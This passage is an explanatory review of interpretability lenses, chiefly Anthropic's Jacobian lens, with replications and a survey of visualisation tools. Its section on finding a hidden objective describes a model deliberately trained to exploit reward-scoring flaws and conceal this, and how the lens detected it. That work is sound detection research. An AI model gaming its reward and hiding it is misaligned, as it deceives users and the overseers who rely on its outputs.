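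One prompt tells the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the readings begin with "arithmetic" and "math", continue with "nine" and then "seven", and end with "edly", the rest of the word the model is copying. The output contains no arithmetic. With other prompts, the readings include the function of a protein given as a sequence of letters, or signs of a bug that nobody has pointed out in a piece of code.

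In Claude Opus 4.5, the lens shows the order of the steps in a longer calculation, "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7". 21 reaches the top of the readings around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers checked this order with a causal test that doesn't use the lens. They averaged hidden states over many prompts in which an intermediate result had one value, did the same for another value, and added the difference to the state at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer accordingly around layer 71, replacing 42 around layer 79, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. For this prompt, at least, the intermediate results appeared in the readings at the layers where the model uses them.

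The first third may be noisy because the early layers don't contain such concepts yet, or because they encode them in a way that an average Jacobian can't read, since these layers are furthest from the output. An experiment with ambiguous words gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the mixture reached a threshold, then jumped to the other. The researchers measured this directly from the hidden states, so the change at layer 38 isn't an artefact of the lens. However, the result doesn't rule out readable concepts in earlier layers, and the paper leaves the question open.

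### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

The main comparison uses the six sets of prompts on which the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens. A lens counts as finding a prompt's intermediate concept if the concept is among its top k tokens at any layer. The score combines success rates over a range of k, and a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. It beat both other lenses even when computed from only 10 prompts.

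This score counts successes but doesn't penalize irrelevant tokens, so a lens could do well and still mislead someone who doesn't know which concept to look for. Nanda expects many false positives in practice and would like data on how often they occur.

The ranking reverses when the aim is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens is worst, with readings that through most of the model have a higher KL divergence from the final output than even the logit lens's. The researchers regard this as a strength, because they want the lens to show intermediate steps. The two goals therefore conflict to some extent, and a lens's performance on one is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

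Neither lens is much use before about layer 38. The Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens mainly between layers 38 and 58, where it starts to find intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. On the question whose answer is "red", it shows "color" in these layers, then "Mars" and finally "red", while the logit lens produces fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The two converge from about layer 62, and all three lenses agree in the last few layers. The paper describes the logit lens as very useful in practice despite its noise, so someone who only needs the later layers may lose little by using the simpler method.

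### Swapping one concept for another

Each row of the matrix W_U J_l is a direction in the hidden state that belongs to one token. The paper calls these rows J-lens vectors and uses them to edit states as well as read them. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the experimenter finds how much of each vector the state contains, swaps the two amounts and leaves everything else unchanged:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

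V contains the two vectors, and c contains the two amounts. For example, if the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 3, 2).

Neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, "8", contains the word "spider". After the swap at every token position, the model answers "6". The researchers repeated this with 50 two-step questions, replacing each concept with a random one from the same category. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Swaps along the directions of the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded substantially less often in all three models.

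A swap could also work because the vector for "ant" points partly towards "6", in which case the edit would insert the answer directly. To test this, the researchers swapped the answers instead of the intermediate concepts and compared the depths at which the two edits took effect. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the median case, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

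Success depended heavily on the kind of concept. In another experiment, the researchers swapped one country for another in questions about capitals, languages, continents and currencies, and the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 trials. When they swapped number words, it changed to match in none of 48. Doubling the strength of the edit helped in some categories. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or the direction for a number word doesn't match the one the model uses.

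The swaps also show that a lens can read information that the model doesn't always use. Sonnet 4.5 read eight short passages whose language was obvious but not stated. The name of the language appeared in the lens readings about equally often in four kinds of task. A swap from "Spanish" to "French" changed the model's answers in two of them. The model said that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. The swap didn't affect the other two tasks, in which the model continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

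The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. When it continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks them at about the right column, which requires an estimate of the line's length. No numbers appear in the readings during this task, although they do when the model is asked for the number of characters.

### Removing the J-space

A model has far more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so combinations of them could produce practically any hidden state. The paper therefore limits the J-space to states that combine only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative coefficients. The J-space part of a real hidden state is the nearest such combination. This part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the hidden states beyond what random directions would explain.

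This small part has a large effect for its size on two-step questions. For 90 of these questions, the researchers found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging states over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They then split this direction into its J-space part, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The latter figure fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value.

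In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from the state at every token position, over a band of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten most likely tokens in the model's normal output, so that the model wouldn't fail merely because it could no longer say the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to almost zero. Scores for sentiment classification, multiple-choice knowledge questions and finding answers in a passage stayed close to normal. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

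The paper concludes that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, while more automatic processing can do without it. However, this distinction is partly a description of the results. The researchers admit that they can't predict whether a given task will need the J-space, and a reader might not have guessed that translation needs it but multiple-choice questions don't.

### Finding a hidden objective

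Researchers can use the lens to look for aims that a model conceals. In one test, they examined a model that other Anthropic staff had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this from users. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens of the Jacobian lens, even when the question was a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the trained model.

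Nanda calls the result impressive because teams of researchers had worked hard to find this objective. But he suspects that such narrow training can make a model represent the trained topic all the time, a problem that Cywiński and colleagues also ran into with their early secret-keeping models. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour than for confirming them.

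### Single tokens and other limits

The most obvious limit is the vocabulary. The lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and the reader has to guess the rest. The researchers tried to get around this with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word but stop just before it. They then averaged the hidden states at the end of each word's passages and adjusted each average to distinguish it from those for other words.

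The template lens found concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens quickly got worse as the number of tokens grew. But the new method needs a list of words in advance and a few hundred runs of the model for each word. Like the tuned lens, it relies on correlations with the output and sometimes shows the answer too early.

A reading is also just a list of tokens, so one that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. At some positions in the middle layers, the researchers can't make sense of the top tokens, and they don't know whether these are noise from the averaging or content they fail to recognise.

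The linear approximation adds another source of error. A Jacobian for a single prompt is exact for tiny changes to that prompt's states. The averaged matrix is less accurate, but it provides one map that works on any text. Nanda thinks the resulting errors matter more for interventions than for readings. Subtracting an inexact vector removes only part of a concept, and a stronger subtraction also magnifies the part of the vector unrelated to the concept.

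### Replications on Qwen and GPT-2

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had early access to the paper and tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 sequences of 128 tokens and left out the first four positions, where the hidden states were unusually long. Nanda's commentary reports that the core claims held up, but the individual results are mixed:

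| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Division into bands of layers | Similar, but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Swapping the item the model reports thinking of | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts and misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well |
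| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step questions are the most important of these because they were central to the claim that the model uses the intermediate concepts. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, but in Qwen, swapping the answer was more effective. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be so closely related that editing "France" partly edits "Paris". That is plausible, but the claim about intermediate steps still has much less support in Qwen than in Claude. Nanda attributes the failures on poetry and arithmetic to possible mistakes in the experiment or to the weaker model.

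Qwen's vocabulary contains Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). In the Qwen work, these tokens appeared in the readings for puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry whose genre wasn't yet clear more often than in those for encyclopedia articles. When the researchers pushed the hidden states away from these tokens, the model more often missed that a sentence was a pun or that a poem should rhyme. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that the concepts a lens can show depend partly on which phrases the tokeniser stores as one token.

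The lens takes fairly little computation, even for a large model. For Qwen3.5-397B, computing it from four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors. The resulting lens seemed to work reasonably well, although the team didn't check it thoroughly.

In an informal test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did clearly worse than the logit lens. The tester computed the Jacobian lens from 30 sequences, then compared the ranks that the two lenses gave to the model's own top prediction on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-2 Small, the median rank was between 1 and 43 with the logit lens, but in the thousands in early layers with the Jacobian lens. Using 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result.

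Much of this agrees with Anthropic's own finding that the Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. A second result is harder to explain. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the tester compared the probabilities each lens gave to the next five tokens of the text. Averaging over later positions should help the Jacobian lens here, but it did worse on all five tokens by 8 to 9 nats, which means its probabilities were lower by a factor of roughly 3,000 or more. In the medium-sized model, the gap grew for tokens further ahead. However, the test covered only words that actually follow in the text, not unspoken intermediate concepts, which a model as small as GPT-2 may rarely compute.

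Token frequency affected the scores of both lenses. GPT-2's output step adds a fixed amount to each token's score in every reading, and these amounts tend to be higher for common tokens (their correlation with the logarithm of token frequency was 0.66). Without them, the rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A good rank can therefore be partly due to a general bias towards common tokens. But even without these amounts, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-2 Small, so frequency doesn't explain the difference.

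The same preference produced a misleading success when the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l. The Jacobian lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but across all 60 prompts it gave only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas.

How the tester computed the lens also made a large difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far worse than the logit lens. GPT-2 is a favourable case for the logit lens. The test gives good reason not to use the Jacobian lens for next-token predictions in small models. Testing the Jacobian lens for its main purpose would require prompts with known intermediate steps that GPT-2 can demonstrably carry out.

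### The global workspace interpretation

The paper also makes a larger claim, that the J-space works like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space where all of them can use it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, see close parallels in Claude, which can report the contents of the J-space, use them for many tasks and hold only a few unrelated ideas there at a time. They also describe important differences, since a transformer has no recurrent loops within a single pass through its layers, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. In the same collection, researchers at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, call the evidence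 significant but the case for a workspace inconclusive, partly because nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised modules. Anthropic says the results don't establish whether Claude feels anything. The lens could be a good way to read intermediate steps even if the comparison with the brain is wrong. Nanda accepts most of the technical findings but takes no firm position on the comparison.

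## Flat grids and interactive viewers, 2020 to 2026

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer and token position. Most displays reduce each ranking to one word and one colour in a grid, with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. Later tools kept this format but let users see the ranking behind a cell, follow information between cells and, most recently, change a cell and rerun the model.

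### The 2020 grid

The grids in *interpreting GPT* show ten token positions at a time. The input tokens run along the bottom, and the tokens that actually come next run along the top. Layers 0 to 47 go up the side, though nostalgebraist left out every other intermediate layer to keep the plots small. Each cell shows the top token of its reading, and the colour gives that token's logit. An outline means the top token matches the model's final choice. An asterisk in the labels means the final choice was correct.

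Without the omissions, a grid of 48 layers and 10 tokens has 480 cells, each representing 50,257 probabilities. The grid therefore reduces about 24 million numbers to 480 words and 480 shades.

Printing only the top token hides how close the runner-up was. In the earlier toy example, "Paris" and "London" tied at a probability of 0.488 after layer 2. A cell can print only one of them, and "Paris" would look the same as it would with a probability of 0.95. The program's way of breaking the tie would also determine whether the cell gets an outline.

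The colour doesn't solve this problem, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With four tokens, the logits 12, 11, 11 and 11 give the top token a probability of 0.475. The logits 12, 2, 2 and 2 give it more than 0.999, but both cells would have the same colour.

When a grid leaves out every other layer, a reader can locate a change only to within two layers, and a word that leads only at an omitted layer never appears. One layer can matter, as in the Llama 2 experiment described earlier, where adding attention activations from French food words made the model give Paris as the capital of Germany at layer 14 but not at layer 13.

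nostalgebraist also left the input embeddings out of the logit and rank grids, because they differ so much from everything else that they distract the eye. This makes the grids easier to read but removes the jump after the first layer, which the post treats as its most surprising result. Only the KL grids include it.

### Four ways to colour a cell

Besides the logit, a grid's colours can show probability, rank, entropy or KL divergence. The table compares them on the four-token example from the first section, where the final output gives "Paris" 0.94. The confident mistake is an extra, made-up reading that gives "the" 0.94, "Paris" 0.03, "Lyon" 0.02 and "a" 0.01.

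| Reading | Printed token | Its probability | Rank of "Paris" | Entropy (bits) | KL from final output (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | the | 0.50 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Confident mistake | the | 0.94 | 2 | 0.41 | 4.58 |
| Final output | Paris | 0.94 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |

Probability and entropy give the confident mistake almost the same colour as the final output. Rank gives the same colour to both readings that print "the", although "Paris" has a probability of 0.25 in one and 0.03 in the other. KL divergence separates all three, but it doesn't show which tokens cause the difference.

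Rank and KL divergence also compare each layer with the model's final output. If that output is wrong, a middle layer that favours the right answer will score worse than one that favours the same wrong answer. These two measures are useful for finding where the prediction settles into its final form, and entropy is better for finding where it is uncertain. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the informal test described earlier, points out that a lens can also get good ranks by favouring common tokens such as commas.

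The KL colour scale in *interpreting GPT* stops at 30, so values of 31 and 90 look identical. The limit keeps a few very large values from using up most of the scale and making the remaining cells look alike, but it also hides the size of the jump after the first layer.

The rank grid for the model's final choice gives every rank worse than 100 the same colour, while the grid for the input token sets that limit at 1,000. nostalgebraist chose the wider range to make traces of the input visible, but it means that colours aren't comparable between the two rank grids. The two KL grids share a scale, so their colours can be compared.

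### Direction and size

Grids differ in which way their layers run. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) and *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) keep the upward direction used in 2020. Another user of nostalgebraist's code turned the grid over so that the layers run downward. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) puts tokens in rows and runs the layers from left to right. Because information moves only to later layers and never to earlier tokens, an edit appears to spread up and to the right in *MicroLens* but down and to the right in *PatchLens*.

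Size is a more serious problem. An 80-layer model reading 1,000 tokens has 80,000 hidden states, and someone who spent one second on each would need 22 hours. PatchLens fits 8 to 12 layers on the screen, depending on window size. To cover the whole model in ten columns, it would have to show only every eighth layer. The user can set this interval and hide bands of layers, but then the problem of omitted layers returns and is worse.

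### Ecco, 2021

Ecco (Alammar, 2021) is a Python library that draws interactive displays inside a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its results. It builds on nostalgebraist's plots and supports GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. One display lists the top tokens after each layer for a single position. Another shows the rank of every generated token at each layer, with one column per token.

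Ecco also lets users choose which tokens to follow, whether or not the model would output them. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", because the subject is "keys". In the six-layer model DistilGPT-2, "is" ranks above "are" after each of the first five layers, and only the last layer reverses the order. A grid of top tokens might not have shown either word before the last layer.

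In an accompanying article, *Finding the Words to Say* (2021), Alammar asks whether the last layer solves the problem alone or only completes work that several layers share. The ranks can't show which, since earlier layers might encode that the subject is plural without yet affecting the scores of "is" and "are". To find out, researchers would have to change a hidden state, but these displays let users change only the prompt, the model and the tokens they follow. Alammar recommends treating visualisations as a starting point for hypotheses that researchers can test.

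### The LM Transparency Tool, 2024

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) shows only the hidden states that matter for a prediction the user selects. The program traces the prediction backwards through the model, keeps the attention connections and MLPs whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold, and draws them as a graph. The graph is narrow, with few connections, for some predictions and includes much of the input for others.

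Circles in the graph stand for hidden states, two per layer, one after attention and one after the MLP. Clicking a circle opens its logit lens reading, with or without the final normalisation. The panel also lists the tokens that the preceding sub-layer promoted or suppressed most, and the user can narrow the list to one attention head or neuron. In one example, OPT-125M completes the end date of a war that began in 1732. The display shows the MLP at layer 10 promoting numbers above 32, which would place the end of the war after its start.

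Tufanov and colleagues tested the program on models with up to 30 billion parameters. It estimates contributions from a single run of the model, which they say is about 100 times faster than typical methods that patch components. But these estimates don't measure a component's effect on the output. The graph also omits components that fall even slightly below the threshold. Users can lower the threshold, which makes the graph denser, but they can't edit a hidden state. Neither this paper nor Alammar's reports a study with users.

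### InTraVisTo, 2025

InTraVisTo combines a grid, a flow diagram and a way to edit hidden states. Its grid can show the output of a block, the update from attention or the MLP alone, or the state between the two. Users can colour the cells by probability, entropy or the relative size of an update. For example, an attention update of length 1 added to a state of length 9 counts as 10%. This measure ignores the update's direction, so a long update can score highly even if it barely affects the leading tokens.

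The default reading differs from the logit lens. Llama and Mistral models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and Brunello and colleagues found early layers easier to read with the embedding matrix. They therefore mix the two according to depth. For layer l of L, with both matrices in the same orientation, the decoder is

W_l = (1 − l/L) W_E + (l/L) W_U

At layer 8 of 32, the mix is 75% embedding matrix and 25% unembedding matrix. The cells at the bottom of the grid now usually show the input token with a high probability, and those at the top show the predicted token.

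The mixture can create a transition that doesn't exist in the hidden states. Suppose the hidden state is the same at every layer. The embedding matrix gives "is" a score of 4 and "Paris" 0, while the unembedding matrix gives "is" 0 and "Paris" 4. A quarter of the way up, the mixed scores are 3 for "is" and 1 for "Paris". Three quarters of the way up, they are 1 and 3. The grid would show the top prediction going from "is" to "Paris", although only the decoder had changed. Users can check for this by switching to the unembedding matrix alone.

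The second display is a Sankey diagram, which draws flows as bands whose width shows their size. The program starts from the final prediction and works down, dividing the flow at each layer among attention, the MLPs and the residual stream in proportion to their contributions. A diagram of all 32 layers would be very tall, so the published example shows only the top five. Users can also hide all but the largest attention flows.

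Editing works by replacing one token's direction with another's. If e_old and e_new are the two tokens' directions, scaled to length 1, the edited state is

h_new = h + (h · e_old)(e_new − e_old)

With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (3, 1) becomes (0, 4). The user can also replace the whole state.

Brunello and colleagues demonstrate this on a mistake by Mistral 7B. Asked to reverse 13843234, the model wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the position where it should have produced "8", the MLP's update in the fourth-last layer decoded to "8", but the model output "3". When the researchers replaced "3" with "8" in the hidden state, the model wrote 432348313, which has the two swapped digits in the right order but an extra "3" at the end.

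The edit shows that the state at that position affects the output, but not why the model made the mistake. Inserting the direction for "8" supplies the answer, so it could work even if the "8" in the MLP's update had played no part. Brunello and colleagues note that this MLP accounted for 1.7% of the flow, while the other components at the same layer had at least 1.8%. This small difference on one prompt is weak evidence that the correct digit was lost there. The paper reports no user study.

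### Anthropic's viewer, July 2026

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes the viewer that Anthropic's researchers used with the Jacobian lens. The viewer shows a grid of top tokens, and pointing at a cell brings up more detail. Selecting a position lists the top tokens at each layer, and selecting a layer lists them at each position. Users can also pin tokens to add a heatmap of their ranks across the whole grid and line charts that track them by layer and by position.

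In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to count to five and introspect deeply, but it only counts in its answer. With "halfway" and "done" pinned, the viewer shows both words ranking highly as the count progresses, although neither is in the prompt or the answer. "Thoughts" and "consciousness" also rank near the top until the last few layers, where the next token displaces them. A conventional grid would show such words only in the cells where they ranked first.

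Pinning works like Ecco's comparison of chosen tokens, but covers every position at once. It can also encourage people to find what they expect. Someone might notice "halfway" in one cell, pin it and then see a band of good ranks, but they chose the word because it had already appeared. Pinning unrelated words for comparison would help show whether the pattern is unusual.

The viewer reads hidden states but doesn't edit them, and the paper's swaps were separate experiments. Anthropic's library includes a version of the viewer that runs locally, and *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has ready-made lenses for it. Readers can also explore lenses for open models on the website Neuronpedia.

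### MicroLens and the case for editable cells, November 2026

MicroLens puts reading, tracing and editing on one grid. Users can switch between the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, and shade every cell by a chosen word's rank there. For a selected cell, the program shows how much came from the layer below, from attention and from the MLP. It also estimates which earlier tokens supplied the attention update, using both the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors. On a laptop, one run of Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, takes 1 to 4 seconds, and an edit takes 4 to 6.

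The user can push a state towards a word, swap one word's direction for another's, copy in a state from another prompt, or add the difference between two prompts' states. After an edit, the program recomputes the layers above and shades the cells that changed.

The main example is the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The Jacobian lens ranks "Texas" highly at the token "Dallas" from layer 6, while the top word there is still "Dallas". At the last token, "Texas" enters the top five at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. A static grid would look the same whether the model uses "Texas" to find "Austin" or produces "Texas" only as a by-product of processing "Dallas".

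An edit can distinguish the two explanations. Replacing Texas with California should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" if the model uses the state, and leave it unchanged otherwise. At the "Dallas" token in layer 21, the swap changed the answer from "Austin" with 92% probability to "Sacramento" with 89%. The same swap at the last token in layer 25 made the model answer "California" instead of its capital.

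Zahedi and colleagues repeated the test on US cities and on cities in other countries, using the country in place of the state. They kept only the prompts that the model normally answers correctly, 25 of 46 for US cities and 30 of 51 for other cities. The table shows how often a swap produced the capital of the new state or country.

| Position of the swap | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
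| City token, best layer | 92% | 98% |
| Last token, best layer | 8% | 22% |

They conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token and doesn't use the copy at the last token. The first claim has strong support, since random edits never had the same effect. The second depends on an edit that failed, and some of their other results show why that is weaker evidence.

In tasks that ask for a word's opposite or its French translation, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions worked at most 1% of the time. But copying the new word's whole state worked for 80% of the antonyms and 88% of the translations, so the state contained information that the model used and the swap failed to change. The same may be partly true of the last token in the Dallas question. Copying the whole state there redirects the answer from layer 25 onwards, so the state carries something the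 model needs, even if it isn't "Texas" in the form the lens reads.

Whether an edit works also depends on which lens supplies its direction. Pushing the last token along the logit lens's direction made the model output a chosen word for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards. The Jacobian lens's direction reached that level only at layers 22 to 30. But the Jacobian lens did much better at swapping a country at the country's own token, succeeding 73% of the time at its best layer, compared with 2% for the logit lens at the same layer. A user who tried only one direction could easily conclude, wrongly, that a cell has no effect on the output.

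A successful edit can also mislead. Swapping "undue" for "rural" changed the model's answer from "due" to "urban", but this was the only one of 100 antonym pairs for which the swap worked. An editable cell lets a user test a reading immediately, but the test covers only one prompt, one position and one kind of edit. Zahedi and colleagues found their patterns in the viewer, then checked them with scripts on many prompts.

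Another experiment, which involved no edits, looked for answers that appear before the model writes out its reasoning. The model correctly answered 258 of 400 questions, which were divided into four groups of 100. Among the questions it answered correctly, the Jacobian lens ranked the right answer first somewhere in the prompt for 92% of those about a single fact and 43% of those that combined two facts. Plausible wrong answers came first at most 5% of the time in both groups. For puzzles about putting objects in order, the right answer came first in only 5% of cases, less often than a wrong one. These readings suggest that the model often has an answer before it explains itself, but not that it uses that answer to write the explanation. The obvious next test, as the paper says, is to swap the answer before the reasoning starts. No outside users have evaluated MicroLens.

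### PatchLens and its users, November 2026

PatchLens offers the same combination of reading and editing to people with no background in AI research. The user enters two similar prompts, such as one that stops before naming the Eiffel Tower's city and one that stops before naming the Colosseum's. Each prompt gets its own logit lens grid, where every cell shows the top token and darker shading means higher probability. Clicking a cell lists its ten most probable tokens and highlights the earlier cells that could have influenced it.

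Users can drag a cell from one grid to the same layer of the other to copy its hidden state, and a third grid shows the result. In the example, the state at "Tower" after layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying it to the last piece of "Colosseum" changes the final answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The models run on remote servers, so users can work with models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Lincroft and colleagues chose the plain logit lens because the trained and computed lenses must be prepared separately for each model.

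In an initial workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens in a programming notebook. Ten were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, and participants had trouble relating the grid to the residual stream. Ten students completed the task, and nine of them found something potentially interesting in their own prompts but struggled to turn it into a general conclusion. Several participants asked for a way to test whether the model used what they had seen, which led the researchers to combine reading with patching.

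Ten other philosophy students then tried the first complete version for two hours. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average was 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. In response, Lincroft and colleagues added a walkthrough and more explanations. They kept the dense layout, which two students found crowded, because it shows the progression across layers at once.

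The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive web page that shows the components of GPT-2. The researchers recruited adults online who had no formal background in AI but at least a moderate interest in how it works. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the tools and analysed results from 61 people, with a median age of 38. The PatchLens group followed a tutorial with nine units and 18 example prompts. Both groups then rated their experience, took a 13-question multiple-choice test on how language models produce text, and rated their own understanding. The researchers planned for each session to take an hour.

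| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Different prompts of their own or extended from examples | 211 | 27 |

The knowledge test was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, and the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20. One question depended on the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial doesn't teach. Without that question, Transformer Explainer's lead shrinks to 0.91 questions out of 12. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI from the start. Participants didn't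 take the test beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much they learned.

The difference in prompts is much clearer, but part of it comes from how the tools are designed. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying new ones, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. PatchLens users often kept the form of a tutorial question and changed its content. For example, one tutorial unit uses "Earlier I told you my favorite color" to show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, and a participant tried a version about a favourite pet.

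Among the ratings of the experience, only mental demand clearly differed between the tools. Both scored below the usability benchmark of 68, with PatchLens at 59.1. In written comments, 34% of PatchLens users mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of Transformer Explainer users. Unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge troubled 45% of Transformer Explainer users and 9% of PatchLens users. However, 38% of PatchLens users had difficulty understanding what the display meant, compared with 24% for Transformer Explainer, so printing words in the cells doesn't make the whole grid easy to read.

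PatchLens users also rated their understanding slightly higher than the other group did, although they answered fewer questions correctly (57% versus 67%). Both differences are uncertain, but they give some reason to worry that a readable grid makes people overconfident. None of the 13 questions tested whether participants could interpret a grid or the result of a patch, so the study can't show whether people who edit cells are less likely to read too much into them. The case for editable cells still depends on examples such as the one about Dallas.

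## Maps, paths and three-dimensional stacks of hidden states

In a grid, a cell's position shows the layer and token of a hidden state but not its values, so two neighbouring cells may hold almost the same vector or very different ones. In other displays, position can represent an entry's index in the vector, coordinates in a projection, or a place in the architecture.

### Every activation in one image

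One developer fitted the activations of Llama 2 7B on a prompt into a single image 1,000 pixels wide. The attention matrices run down the left side in 32 rows, one per layer. On the right, 64 rows alternate between the residual stream and the activations inside the MLPs.

The residual stream of this model has 4,096 entries, so at least four must share each pixel. The developer used max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each group. The groups (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 3) and (3, 3, 3, 3) therefore look the same. Unless the program takes absolute values first, (−9, 0.1, 0, 0.2) becomes 0.2 and the entry with the largest magnitude disappears.

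The order of the entries is also arbitrary. Shuffling the 4,096 dimensions in the same way throughout the model would leave every output the same, but it would change the image and which numbers max-pooling groups together. The developer liked the look of the images but doubted that they would help much with interpretability. That doubt seems right for patterns along a row.

Comparisons down a column make more sense, because a column stands for the same entries in every layer. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured the correlation between each entry's value and its value one sub-layer earlier in Llama 3.1 8B. It was typically above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, which they found surprising in a space without a built-in basis. Much of this correlation arises because each sub-layer adds its update to the existing state. If an update is independent of the state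 and has a quarter of its variance, the correlation between the old and new values is still 0.89.

For a very small model, a display can show every number in the hidden states. *Understanding Transformers Using A Minimal Example* (Timm, 2025) trains a transformer with two layers, hidden states of 20 numbers and a vocabulary of 19 tokens. It draws each hidden state as a stack of five boxes, with four numbers setting the height, width, depth and colour of each box. The layers run from front to back. Given "i like spicy so i like", a sentence that wasn't in the training data, the model correctly predicts "chili", and the boxes at the last token come to resemble those of the "chili" embedding.

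This comparison works because the model, like GPT-2, ties its embedding and unembedding weights. But all 20 numbers enter the logit in the same way, while a viewer may notice a change in colour more than one in height. At a width of 4,096, each state would need 1,024 boxes.

### Drawing a path through the layers

Principal component analysis, or PCA, reduces each state to a few coordinates. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If μ is the average state and v₁ and v₂ are the first two directions, each of length 1, a state's place on the map is

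(x, y) = ((h − μ) · v₁, (h − μ) · v₂)

Joining the points for one token position in order of depth gives its path through the layers.

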